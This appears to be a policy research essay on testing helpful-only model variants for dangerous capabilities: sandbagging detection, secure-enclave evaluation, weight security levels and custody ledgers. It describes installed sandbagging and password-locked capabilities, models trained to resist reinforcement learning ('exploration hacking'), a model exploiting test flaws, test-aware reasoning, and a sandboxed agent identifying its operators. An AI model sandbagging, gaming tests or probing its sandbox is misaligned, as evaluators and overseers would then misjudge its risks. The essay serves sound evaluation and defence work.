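A blue team had to work out which of five models were hiding something. It first spent up to 160 person-hours without being able to train the models, and classified only one correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three honest models and declared only Cedar, which was hiding something, fit for deployment.

The team then got up to 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It caught Cedar and stopped suspecting one honest model, but it also stopped suspecting Oak, so it ended with two correct out of five. It had run out of time to train Oak on hacking exercises. Training on other tasks had not improved Oak's hacking score, and the team wrongly took this as a sign that Oak was honest.

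Later analysis, done with the answers known, showed that the team could have brought out everything Cedar and Oak were hiding on a task by training them on a single correct demonstration of it. Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals almost to zero, but it brought out nothing they were hiding and lowered their scores on most tests. Some earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, perhaps because their examples were closer to the tests.

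The experiment's most important finding for the choice between developer and evaluator is probably that a helpful-only model may comply with every request and still hide an ability. A tester who receives such a model can check for refusals, but checking for sandbagging requires some fine-tuning on the task itself.

Fine-tuning was much less reliable as a measure of how much ability a model had been hiding. Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points after one demonstration, but its password raised the score by only 13. Two honest models gained 10 points on some tests. On tic-tac-toe, several models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning to remove sandbagging, but they warn that a higher score afterward doesn't prove the model was sandbagging.

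The red team installed these behaviours directly, and a model that worked out for itself when to underperform might be easier or harder to expose. So far, there is little sign that ordinary models do this. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores could lead to restrictions on it, the model still answered almost every question correctly. This result is not fully reassuring, because in 52% of samples the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test.

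Follow-up work found that the type of training matters. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the successes that a model produces. One common method compares the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts, so if every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing about the task. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid successful attempts. These models kept their low scores under reinforcement learning, both in a biology set-up modelled on OpenAI's gpt-oss study and in tests of AI research skills. Direct training on harmless worked examples quickly restored the abilities.

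This exposes a possible weakness in OpenAI's approach, which relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Nothing suggests that gpt-oss had hidden capabilities, and OpenAI also tried training on examples of successful hacking, which made no difference. But a developer that wants others to believe a low score should probably use both kinds of training and report both results.

Another method may not require a new variant. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes changing a few of a model's intermediate numbers while it runs to match their values when the model answers honestly. In eleven models with installed passwords, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between hidden and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. An adjustment worked out on grade-school science questions also brought out hidden hazardous knowledge, so an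 evaluator might not have to reveal secret questions to the developer.

The method needs an example of honest behaviour to copy, which a tester may not have for an unfamiliar model. The right adjustment also depends on whether the sandbagging came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Detecting sandbagging from intermediate numbers is even less reliable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that the performance of such detectors varies from model to model, and that they often miss forms of deception they were not built for.

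### Ways to divide the work

In one compromise, the developer trains the variant to the evaluator's specification. The evaluator states which attacker the variant should represent, how much computing power to use, which subjects to cover and how many refusals it will accept. METR's review of gpt-oss came close to this, but METR made its recommendations after OpenAI had designed the method, and OpenAI could reject them. An agreed specification would give the evaluator grounds to send back a variant that didn't meet it.

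Bowen and colleagues' definition of a version without safeguards could serve as an acceptance test. Such a version should comply with every request it can fulfil and do at least as well as the public model on subjects where neither refuses. An evaluator can check both by asking the model questions, without access to the weights. The second check matters because careless removal of refusals can damage a model, as the falling scores in the UK AISI experiment showed. Neither check would have caught Cedar, though, and a government can't put a secret threat model into a specification that the developer will read.

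The developer could also train the variant while the evaluator inspects a sample of the work. The evaluator could examine some of the training data, check whether scores were still rising when training stopped, and ask the developer to rerun a short stretch of training from a saved copy. This would be easier with the evaluator's staff on the premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk work, including access to training environments. METR tried a limited form of this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks testing the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In a later six-day investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved.

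Neither visit concerned dangerous variants, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues concentrate on how developers use AI internally. But the same arrangement could cover the training of a variant, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators. Inspectors can confirm that the developer did what its records describe, but they can't rule out that a better method would have produced a higher score. If scores never rise during reinforcement learning, the model may be unable to do the task or may be failing deliberately. Jang and colleagues found that monitoring the model's reasoning and actions, or adding random noise to its weights, could detect the resisting models they had built.

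The most thorough compromise is for the developer and the evaluator to each make a variant separately, then compare scores on questions that neither used for training. If one made a mistake, the other may not have repeated it, so their scores may differ. Matching scores are weaker evidence when both variants start from the same helpful-only model, since they may inherit the same fault. Making two variants also costs the most and leaves the most variants to protect.

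Most of the benefit would remain if the developer did the expensive training and the evaluator then fine-tuned the finished variant on a few worked examples of each important task. If the score barely changes, simple blocks are unlikely. A large increase would need an explanation. Experiments by Che and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues both suggest that such short training is powerful, and it requires neither a large budget nor a copy of the weights. It seems the best use of an evaluator's limited resources, provided the evaluator trains on the task it is worried about and not on a convenient substitute.

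### When the two scores disagree

Suppose a developer and an evaluator each make a variant of the same model and test it on the same 100 questions about solving problems in a biology laboratory. The developer's variant gets 42 right. The evaluator's variant, fine-tuned on 200 other questions by the same authors, gets 61. The 19-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about seven points if the two results are treated as independent.

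When the developer's and evaluator's variants score differently, averaging the scores would be a mistake. If both scores are valid, the model can do at least as well as the higher one, and the lower one only shows that one side elicited less of that ability. If the evaluator's variant scored higher because its training included test material, that score is invalid, and so is the average. The possible explanations for the gap imply different results, which the developer and evaluator can check.

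| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's variant still refuses | Its missing points are mostly refusals or evasive answers, and harmless versions of the same questions close the gap |
| The developer trained too little | Its scores were still rising when training stopped, and they rise gradually with more examples |
| The model is hiding an ability | There are few refusals, but the score jumps after one or two demonstrations of the task |
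| The evaluator trained too close to the test | Its score falls on new questions by different authors, while the developer's stays about the same |
| The two sides used different tools or time limits | The gap shrinks when both variants run in the same set-up |
| One variant found a shortcut in the scoring | A person reading the answers rejects many that the automatic scoring accepted |

Shortcuts can greatly change a model's measured capability. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks about 13 hours long. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

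In this example, the easiest check is to read the answers. The developer's variant refused 20 of the 100 questions and got 42 of the other 80 right, or 52.5%. If it would have done equally well on the 20 it refused, refusals account for between 10 and 11 points of the gap. That assumption may be wrong, because the questions a model refuses are often the most specialised.

Next, the two sides commission 100 new questions from different authors and run both variants with the same tools. The developer's variant refuses 21 and gets 41 right, which is 52% of those it attempts. The evaluator's variant refuses none and gets 53 right. That is eight points below its earlier score, while the developer's score has hardly changed. Both sides had made a mistake: the developer left refusals in place, and the evaluator's training was too close to its test. The best estimate is now about 53%, well above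 the developer's first figure and well below the evaluator's.

Suppose instead that the developer's variant had refused nothing and the evaluator's had scored 61 again on the new questions. The evaluator could then fine-tune the developer's variant on a single demonstration. A jump from 42 to about 60 would suggest that something had been blocking an existing ability, while a slow climb over hundreds of examples would point to a lack of training. A jump wouldn't prove sandbagging, because one demonstration may teach a model the expected form of the answer. Honest models in the UK AISI experiment also improved in this way, by 10 points on some tests and much more on tic-tac-toe.

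These checks could take days or weeks, and the developer has to decide how to protect the model in the meantime. It should probably act on the higher score. If 61 turns out to be too high, the developer will have added some unnecessary security and perhaps delayed the release. If it relies on 42 and that score is too low, it may already have released the model with safeguards that are too weak.

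## Infrastructure for testing and fine-tuning without handing over weights

Where a variant runs affects who could copy its weights and who can read the evaluator's test data, and most arrangements protect only one of the two.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who could copy the weights | Who can read the test data | What work it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query interface run by the developer | Developer | Tester and developer | Fine-tuning, study of the model's internal calculations, tests with secret questions |
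| Fine-tuning service that keeps the result on the developer's servers | Developer | Tester and developer | Training methods the service does not offer, training on secret data |
| Secure room at the developer's site | Developer, and a visitor who defeats the room's controls | Tester and usually developer | Tests with secret data, tests that need the evaluator's own computers, visits by people the developer will not admit |
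| Enclave on the evaluator's or government's machines | Developer, and anyone who breaks the enclave | Tester, and anyone who breaks the enclave | Models too large for the enclave hardware, code the developer has not approved, tests that need the open internet |
| Neutral host | Developer, and the host if it uses ordinary servers | Tester, and the host if it uses ordinary servers | Tests with material that either side may not give to the host |

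A query interface protects the weights well, but the developer's servers have to read every question to answer it. Developers often promise not to log test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) warns that questions could still end up in later training data by accident, and cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A government institute whose questions draw on secret intelligence probably can't accept that risk.

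With a fine-tuning service, the developer can also read the tester's training examples. Uploading examples can reveal more than asking questions, because examples usually include the correct answers. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for that body, already listed secure fine-tuning methods among the tools the institute might build. A service that rejected harmful examples would be of little use for this work, so Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning.

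In a secure room on the developer's premises, the evaluator's staff use the developer's machines. The developer can give them deeper access there because it controls what they bring in and take out. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including background checks, escorts and a ban on wireless connections from visitors' own devices.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site work for this reason, but call it "currently unfeasible" on legal and political grounds. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments may treat foreign inspectors as spies or as a threat to their sovereignty. These are good reasons not to expect compulsory cross-border inspections any time soon, but they don't rule out voluntary visits, which Tlaie and Farrell recommend in the meantime. Developers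 sometimes agree to such visits, as Anthropic did when it hosted METR for three weeks in March 2026.

A secure room protects files better than it protects ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the US research organisation RAND warns that valuable design knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Working in a secure room also requires the evaluator to put its test data on a machine the developer owns.

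A neutral host is a third party, such as a cloud company or public research centre, that runs the model for both sides. Tlaie and Farrell mention the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for examining large models remotely, as an early example of the tools such a host would need. On ordinary servers, however, the host's administrators could read both the weights and the test data, so each side would have to trust the host instead of the other side.

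Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but Tlaie and Farrell consider it far from ready for modern language models. They think secure enclaves are the most promising option. An enclave can run on machines belonging to the evaluator, the developer or a neutral host.

### How an enclave session works

Suppose a government institute wants to test a helpful-only model on its own machines, using biology questions that the developer must not see. The developer sends the encrypted weights and keeps the key. When the institute starts an enclave, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an administrator who inspects the memory from outside the enclave sees only scrambled data.

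Before releasing the key to the weights, the developer needs to know what software the enclave is running, which it can check through remote attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running that layer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. The chip then signs a report that contains the hashes, a random number the developer has just supplied, and a public key the enclave has just created. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only this enclave can decrypt it.

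The developer checks that the signature is genuine, that the random number is its own (otherwise the report could be an old one), and that the hashes match the software it agreed to. Trask and colleagues want outsiders to be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hashes, because a hash is little use to someone who doesn't know which software produced it. The institute makes the same checks, because it also has secrets to protect.

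If everything matches, the developer encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. The enclave recovers that key with its own private key and uses it to decrypt the weights, which the institute already has in encrypted form. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order, so that the enclave attests first and the developer then encrypts the weights with a key made for that session.

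The institute sends its questions into the enclave in the same way. Inside, one program can read both the weights and the questions, but neither organisation can see the other's data. The developer and the institute both have to approve this program in advance, because an unapproved program could copy the weights to the institute or the questions to the developer.

Approval is harder when the code is secret. The developer's software for running the model may contain trade secrets, and the institute's scoring code may reveal what the institute is looking for. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

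Fine-tuning could follow the same steps. The institute would send in training examples, which the developer would never see. The approved program would then train and test the variant without letting it leave the enclave, so the institute would never have a usable copy.

When the test ends, the enclave releases only what both sides have agreed to, perhaps a score or the model's full answers. Limiting the amount of output also protects the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and each session can export at most ten megabytes, an institute would need at least 100,000 sessions to smuggle out all the weights.

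The enclave then shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key, which makes anything left in memory unreadable. The encrypted weights may remain on the institute's disk, but nobody can use them until the developer releases the decryption key again.

### Trials so far

Most of the public trials have used PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets organisations run approved code on data they don't share. OpenMined demonstrated it with the research group EleutherAI, which held a private collection of more than 200,000 training documents, some from a non-public UK AISI dataset. An outside evaluator wrote a program to search the collection for three fairly harmless biological agents and tried it on invented data in the same format. EleutherAI reviewed the program, ran it on the real documents and returned a summary. The demonstration didn't use an enclave or test a model.

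The search found 79% of the known documents about the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, but only 57% of those about influenza. Such weaknesses were hard to spot because nobody on the evaluator's side could see the data being searched. EleutherAI could also read the evaluator's program, and the evaluator had to trust that EleutherAI had run it on the promised data.

Enclaves are supposed to remove the need for that trust. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic. It ran in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with an enclave mode. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's questions, so neither side risked a real secret.

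The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the program. A real evaluation would involve far more code to review. Charnock and colleagues list the need for all parties to be online at once as one practical drawback of enclaves.

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tried a larger model on cheaper hardware. They ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU, compressing each weight to 4 bits to make the model fit. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but based on its own prices, this is the ratio for ordinary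 processors without an enclave.

The enclave itself caused little of the slowdown, since the same number of processor cores produced only 2.04 tokens a second without it. A more serious problem for capability testing is that the model in the enclave scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed version on the GPU scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to the compression and to a shorter limit on the text the model could process. An evaluator who tested such a reduced version so that it would fit in the enclave could underestimate how dangerous the full model is.

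*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced the first tests in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. AVERI, an independent institute that studies AI auditing, tested it with unused prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses.

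Google has not said how many weights the model has or what the tests cost. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown below 5%, but they take this figure from NVIDIA's published tests, not from the pilots. Schnabl and colleagues had predicted an overhead of about five times, even for a version of their system with suitable GPUs.

The Gemini pilots are the best evidence so far that an enclave can keep a commercial model secret from the tester and a private test secret from the developer. The enclave was in Google's own cloud, so the pilots are weaker evidence that a developer would send its weights to someone else's machines. The pilots also involved only queries, not fine-tuning, and Google and its partners do not mention using a helpful-only version of the model.

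NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research project on testing with confidential models, data or benchmarks. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* reproduces a grant entry in which the funder Open Philanthropy recommended $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's enclave work. At that price, the technology is still at the research stage, and a small evaluator could not set it up for a single test.

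### Where enclaves fall short

Users of an enclave must trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever writes the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues argue that users are safe unless the cloud company and the manufacturer collude against them. In the Gemini pilots, however, Google was both the cloud company and the developer. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system from its source code. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the set-up, but a government with secret questions might not accept it.

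A bug in any layer of the software could expose the weights or the test data. Since 2025, researchers have also disclosed attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine defeat the protection of some enclaves. This is a particular problem when the evaluator hosts the machine, because the developer is relying on the enclave to keep secrets from people who have that access.

Using enclaves from several manufacturers is only a partial solution, because one broken enclave would be enough to leak the secrets. Schnabl and colleagues point out that repeating a test on different systems makes the result easier to trust but also gives the secrets more places to leak from.

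A developer could load a weaker version of the model into a secure enclave, and attestation of the software alone wouldn't reveal the substitution. Schnabl and colleagues address this by including a hash of the weights in the signed result, so others can later check whether a model is the one that was tested. The evaluator still has to test whether a helpful-only model has lost all its refusals and whether a fine-tuned one had enough training, because the hash can't show either.

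Size is the most obvious technical barrier. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That would fill 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, with no room left for calculations, and fine-tuning usually needs more memory than answering questions. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves spread across many machines as their next milestone. After the 2024 pilot, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues observed that spreading the work out creates a new risk, because the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of the model.

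Enclaves are also poorly suited to tests of hacking ability, because they protect secrets partly by restricting what can leave, and a model acting as an attacker needs to send commands to other computers. It could attack simulated networks through a narrow, monitored connection, but every connection is another way for secrets to leak. Ordinary sandboxes already have this problem. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in a sandbox on its research platform had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators.

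Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop automatically if a model tampered with its own weights or test software, because the hashes would no longer match. This seems too optimistic. In the process they describe, the machine computes the hashes as it loads the software, so it would miss later changes unless the approved program kept checking for them.

Even a perfect enclave can't control what happens to dangerous answers after they leave it. In the AVERI pilot, the evaluator's staff decrypted and judged the model's responses. If a helpful-only model had written usable instructions for a weapon, AVERI would have had a copy and Google would not have known. Releasing only a score would avoid this, but then nobody could check the answers for leftover refusals or scoring errors. As a compromise, a few approved people could read the answers on a screen inside a secure room. The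 developer and evaluator could also agree on a misuse monitor to run inside the enclave, which would alert the developer without showing it the questions.

### RAND's security levels and the choice of host

Anyone who hosts usable weights has to protect them against theft, with or without an enclave. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a stronger class of attacker. Tlaie and Farrell apply the same classes to remote evaluations, and the examples below are theirs.

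| Level | Attackers the host should withstand | Example in a remote evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Someone finds an access key that a tester posted online by accident |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | A fake email persuades a tester to reveal a password |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders | A careless evaluator leaves login details in an unprotected file store |
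| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers | Attackers exploit a known flaw that the host has not fixed |
| SL5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations | A state uses an unknown software flaw to steal the weights |

RAND wrote these levels for developers, not evaluators. A reasonable minimum is for a host to meet the level the developer needs for the same model, since a thief will probably attack the less secure of the two and the consequences of theft are the same either way. RAND notes that a thief with the weights needs only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. In 2024, it estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. A thief who stole a helpful-only variant also wouldn't have to remove the refusals.

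For a model that could seriously help criminals, SL3 therefore looks like the lowest acceptable standard. RAND's measures for that level include interfaces that let people use the weights but not copy them, and a well-designed enclave could provide such an interface. A government institute that holds dangerous variants of the most capable models is an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, so it probably needs SL4 or SL5.

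SL5 may not be available yet. In 2024, SecurityWeek reported RAND's view that nobody could then protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. Some of the necessary measures, including hardware that never lets decrypted weights out, could take five years to put in place. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements for data centres, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a US national programme to reach it.

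The evaluator needs far less security if the weights stay with the developer. An evaluator without secret test data has little reason to host an enclave and can use the developer's query interface or fine-tuning service. An evaluator with secret data should host the weights only if its security matches the developer's. Otherwise, it could ask for an enclave in a better-protected data centre, if it can check the software itself.

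## Chain of custody from creation to deletion

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of which copies of a variant exist, who made them and what became of them. The custodian needs this record because it can't secure copies it doesn't know about.

### From evidence bags to copied files

Chain of custody comes from the handling of physical evidence. A police officer who finds a knife seals it in a numbered bag, then signs and dates the label. Everyone who later takes the bag, from the driver to the laboratory technician, signs for it too. If nobody can say who had the knife for two days, the defence can argue that someone swapped or tampered with it.

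Digital investigators follow a similar routine. An examiner connects a seized hard drive through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read the drive but not change it. The examiner copies the drive bit for bit, computes a hash of the drive and of the copy, and checks that the hashes match. The examiner then puts the drive in a locked store and works on the copy. Anyone who doubts the result can recompute the hash.

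In digital forensics, examiners can work on an exact copy of a file without risking the original. A court mainly needs to know whether a file is the one the police seized, and it rarely matters if other copies exist. For the custodian of a helpful-only model, the main danger is another copy in the wrong hands. Signatures on an evidence bag are enough to track a knife because only one person can have it at a time. But copying a model leaves the original in place, and nothing in the two files shows which came first. A custody record for a variant therefore has to track each copy separately and list everyone who can read or run it.

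### The life of a variant

The record should start before the variant exists. Someone with the authority to refuse the request approves it and writes down which test the variant is for, how many copies there may be, who may hold them and when they must be deleted. The developer then trains the variant and registers it under a name, with a number for each copy.

The developer should hash the model's files as soon as training ends, because a later hash can't show whether someone changed them before it was taken. Large models are usually stored as many separate files, so the developer can hash each file and then hash the list of hashes to get one value for the whole model.

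Each transfer needs an entry from both the sender and the recipient. The sender records what it sent, to whom and by what route. The recipient computes the hash on its own machine, compares it with the sender's and signs for the copy. Any temporary copy left on an upload server needs its own entry until someone deletes it. If the tester only gets an account on the developer's servers, no copy is transferred, so the record instead lists who can use the account and when their access starts and ends.

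While the variant is in use, the record lists who ran it, on which machine and for which test. It doesn't need to include the prompts or answers, which an evaluator may want to keep secret. If the tester saves dangerous answers, those files need their own record, since they can outlast the variant. Any change to the weights creates a new variant, which needs its own approval, name and hash, and a note of which model it came from.

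A tester can return a locked drive, but sending back a file leaves a copy behind, so the last step for files is deletion and a signed confirmation. An auditor then checks that every copy in the record is in its recorded location and that the machines hold no unrecorded model files.

| Field | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Name of the variant, number of the copy |
| Descent | Every model it came from, and whether by copying, training, compression or merging |
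| Hash | The value, the method used and the date |
| How it was made | Training data and settings, safeguards removed |
| Approval | Who approved it, for which test, permitted number of copies, expiry date |
| Custodian | A named person and organisation |
| Location and form | Machine, whether encrypted, who has the key, any backups |
| Access | People and accounts that can read, run or change it |
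| Transfers | Sender, recipient, route, time, hash at each end |
| Use | Who ran it, when, where and for which test |
| End | Date and method of deletion, who did it, who witnessed it |
| Discrepancies | Anything that didn't match, and the explanation |

Each entry should carry a time and a signature. It can also include a hash of the previous entry, so that anyone who rewrites an old entry has to rewrite all the later ones too. If both sides keep copies of the record, they can easily spot such a change, but these measures don't help with events that nobody recorded.

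A detailed custody record could undermine an evaluator's independence by revealing to the developer what the evaluator is testing for. In their proposal for embedded evaluators, Charnock and colleagues warn that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes could also undermine independence, though they suggest that agreements could restrict offsite copies and set rules for storing, deleting or escrowing the notes (leaving them with a third party). In the custody record, an evaluator could enter only a hash of its training data, which would give the developer no useful information but would prevent the evaluator from later pretending to have used different data.

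### What a hash proves and what it misses

SHA-256 is a widely used method that turns a file of any size into a hash, a value usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files whose hashes match can be treated as identical.

The hash doesn't show what the model can do, whether it still refuses requests or how many people have it. A mismatch is also weak evidence that two models differ in any important way. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash. So does compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4, although the compressed model may behave much like the original. A short round of fine-tuning also changes the hash, and the resulting model may be more dangerous.

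A thief can defeat a search for known hashes by changing just one of the model's billions of weights. Hash searches mostly find copies that someone forgot about or mislaid, and they are still worth running for that purpose.

The record therefore has to identify each variant and show which models it came from. This is simple when a variant is fine-tuned from one model, but some variants have more than one parent. An add-on has its own hash, and merging it with the original model makes a third file. Developers can also average the weights of several models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an old one's answers, so the new model can acquire some of the old one's abilities without containing any of its weights. If someone trains a model on a helpful-only model's saved answers, the record should link the new model to those answers.

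By default, every descendant should keep its parent's restrictions until someone tests it and approves a change. Otherwise, an evaluator could avoid them by compressing the file.

When there is no record, an investigator who has the weights of two models may still be able to show that one was derived from the other, because a lightly fine-tuned model's weights usually stay numerically close to its parent's. This helps trace a leaked model's origin, but only after the leak.

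### Why deletion is hard to prove

A custodian can give good evidence that one copy is gone. A witness can watch an engineer wipe the drive and then check that the files are unreadable, or watch a shredder destroy the drive. If the copy was encrypted, destroying every copy of the key also makes it unreadable.

All of this evidence is about a particular drive or key. To show that no other copy exists, the custodian would have to search everywhere a copy could be, including places nobody thought to list. Ordinary computer systems make copies automatically. Backup software copies whole disks overnight, and cloud services keep duplicates in case a machine fails. Training software often saves the model at regular intervals, so a six-hour run that saves every hour leaves six variants.

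Deliberate copying is harder still to rule out. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Even if every approved researcher had then deleted the model and honestly certified the deletion, the weights would still have been on BitTorrent.

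A deletion certificate is best read as a statement of what the signer did and knows. Stronger assurance requires controls that were in place while the variant existed. If the weights were readable only inside an enclave, and the enclave could export only a few megabytes at a time, the custodian can argue that no full copy could have left unnoticed. The strength of that argument depends on how secure the enclave was. A custodian who let engineers copy the weights to their own machines can't make this argument, even if everyone thoroughly deletes their files afterwards.

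Deleting a variant also prevents anyone from repeating tests on it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independent evaluation. Retraining from the same recipe would probably give a slightly different model. The developer could instead keep a single encrypted copy and split the key with the evaluator, so that neither can open it alone. That leaves one dangerous file to protect, but it would let someone settle a later dispute about the score.

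### A worked ledger

Suppose a developer makes a helpful-only model and sends it to two evaluators. Evaluator A only asks it questions. Evaluator B fine-tunes it on biology questions and then compresses the result to fit a smaller machine. The ledger below leaves out daily use and shows only the first four characters of each hash.

| No. | Date | Entry | Copy | Hash | Signed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
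| 1 | 2 March | Approve a helpful-only model and two outside copies, to expire on 30 April | | | Developer |
| 2 | 9 March | Register the model | H1, trained from the base model | 7c1e | Developer |
| 3 | 10 March | Send a copy to A | H2, copy of H1 | 7c1e | Developer |
| 4 | 10 March | Receive the copy, hash matches | H2 | 7c1e | A |
| 5 | 11 March | Send a copy to B | H3, copy of H1 | 7c1e | Developer |
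| 6 | 11 March | Receive the copy, hash matches | H3 | 7c1e | B |
| 7 | 16 March | Approve fine-tuning of H3 and compression of the result | | | Developer and B |
| 8 | 20 March | Register the fine-tuned model | F1, trained from H3 | e40b | B |
| 9 | 24 March | Register the compressed model | C1, compressed from F1 | 19d2 | B |
| 10 | 20 April | Delete A's copy | H2 | 7c1e | A and a witness |
| 11 | 22 April | Delete B's three models | H3, F1, C1 | 7c1e, e40b, 19d2 | B and a witness |
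| 12 | 30 April | Audit: five copies registered, four deleted, H1 remains | H1 | 7c1e | Auditor |

Most missing entries would be obvious. Without entry 4, the ledger would show a copy that left the developer and never arrived. Without entry 10, it would show A still holding a copy after the expiry date. If B had registered the compressed model but not the fine-tuned one, C1's entry would list a parent that isn't in the ledger.

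The ledger fails if B fine-tunes the model without asking and registers nothing. Entries 7, 8 and 9 are then missing, and entry 11 covers only H3. The auditor counts three copies registered, two deleted and one remaining, which is what the approval of 2 March allows, but the two most dangerous models are still on B's disks. Searching B's machines for hash 7c1e would not reveal this, because B did delete H3. If C1 appears on the internet a year later, its hash will not match any entry in the ledger.

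Entry 8 therefore matters most, and B's staff shouldn't have to remember to write it. The training software could register each new model automatically and block the saving of any it can't register. The auditor also needs evidence from outside the ledger, such as the activity logs of B's processors. B would need to explain six hours of heavy use on 20 March with no matching entry. Unexplained disk use is another clue, although an add-on may be easy to miss because it can take up less than a hundredth of the full model's space.

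If B had used a fine-tuning service on the developer's servers, the developer would have had its own record of the training. Hosted access therefore helps with record-keeping as well as protecting the weights.

### The RUSI report and access that outlasts its purpose

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published the report by Hurel and colleagues in May 2026. It came out of a taskforce that held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Including those consulted individually, 39 experts took part, among them evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of AI developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access developers are expected to give, though Hurel and colleagues state that their views aren't necessarily Google's.

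The report's central matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps significantly, and "low" means it contributes indirectly or a little. The full matrix also covers settings, training data, test results, connected tools and computing hardware. Its ratings for access to the model itself are as follows.

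| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to rebuild it | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypassing its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to do harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
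| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access carries the highest risk. They call their ratings indicative, because these are expert judgements informed by research and reported incidents, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The conclusion still seems right for ordinary models, since someone with write access can remove safety training or hide a backdoor that affects every later user.

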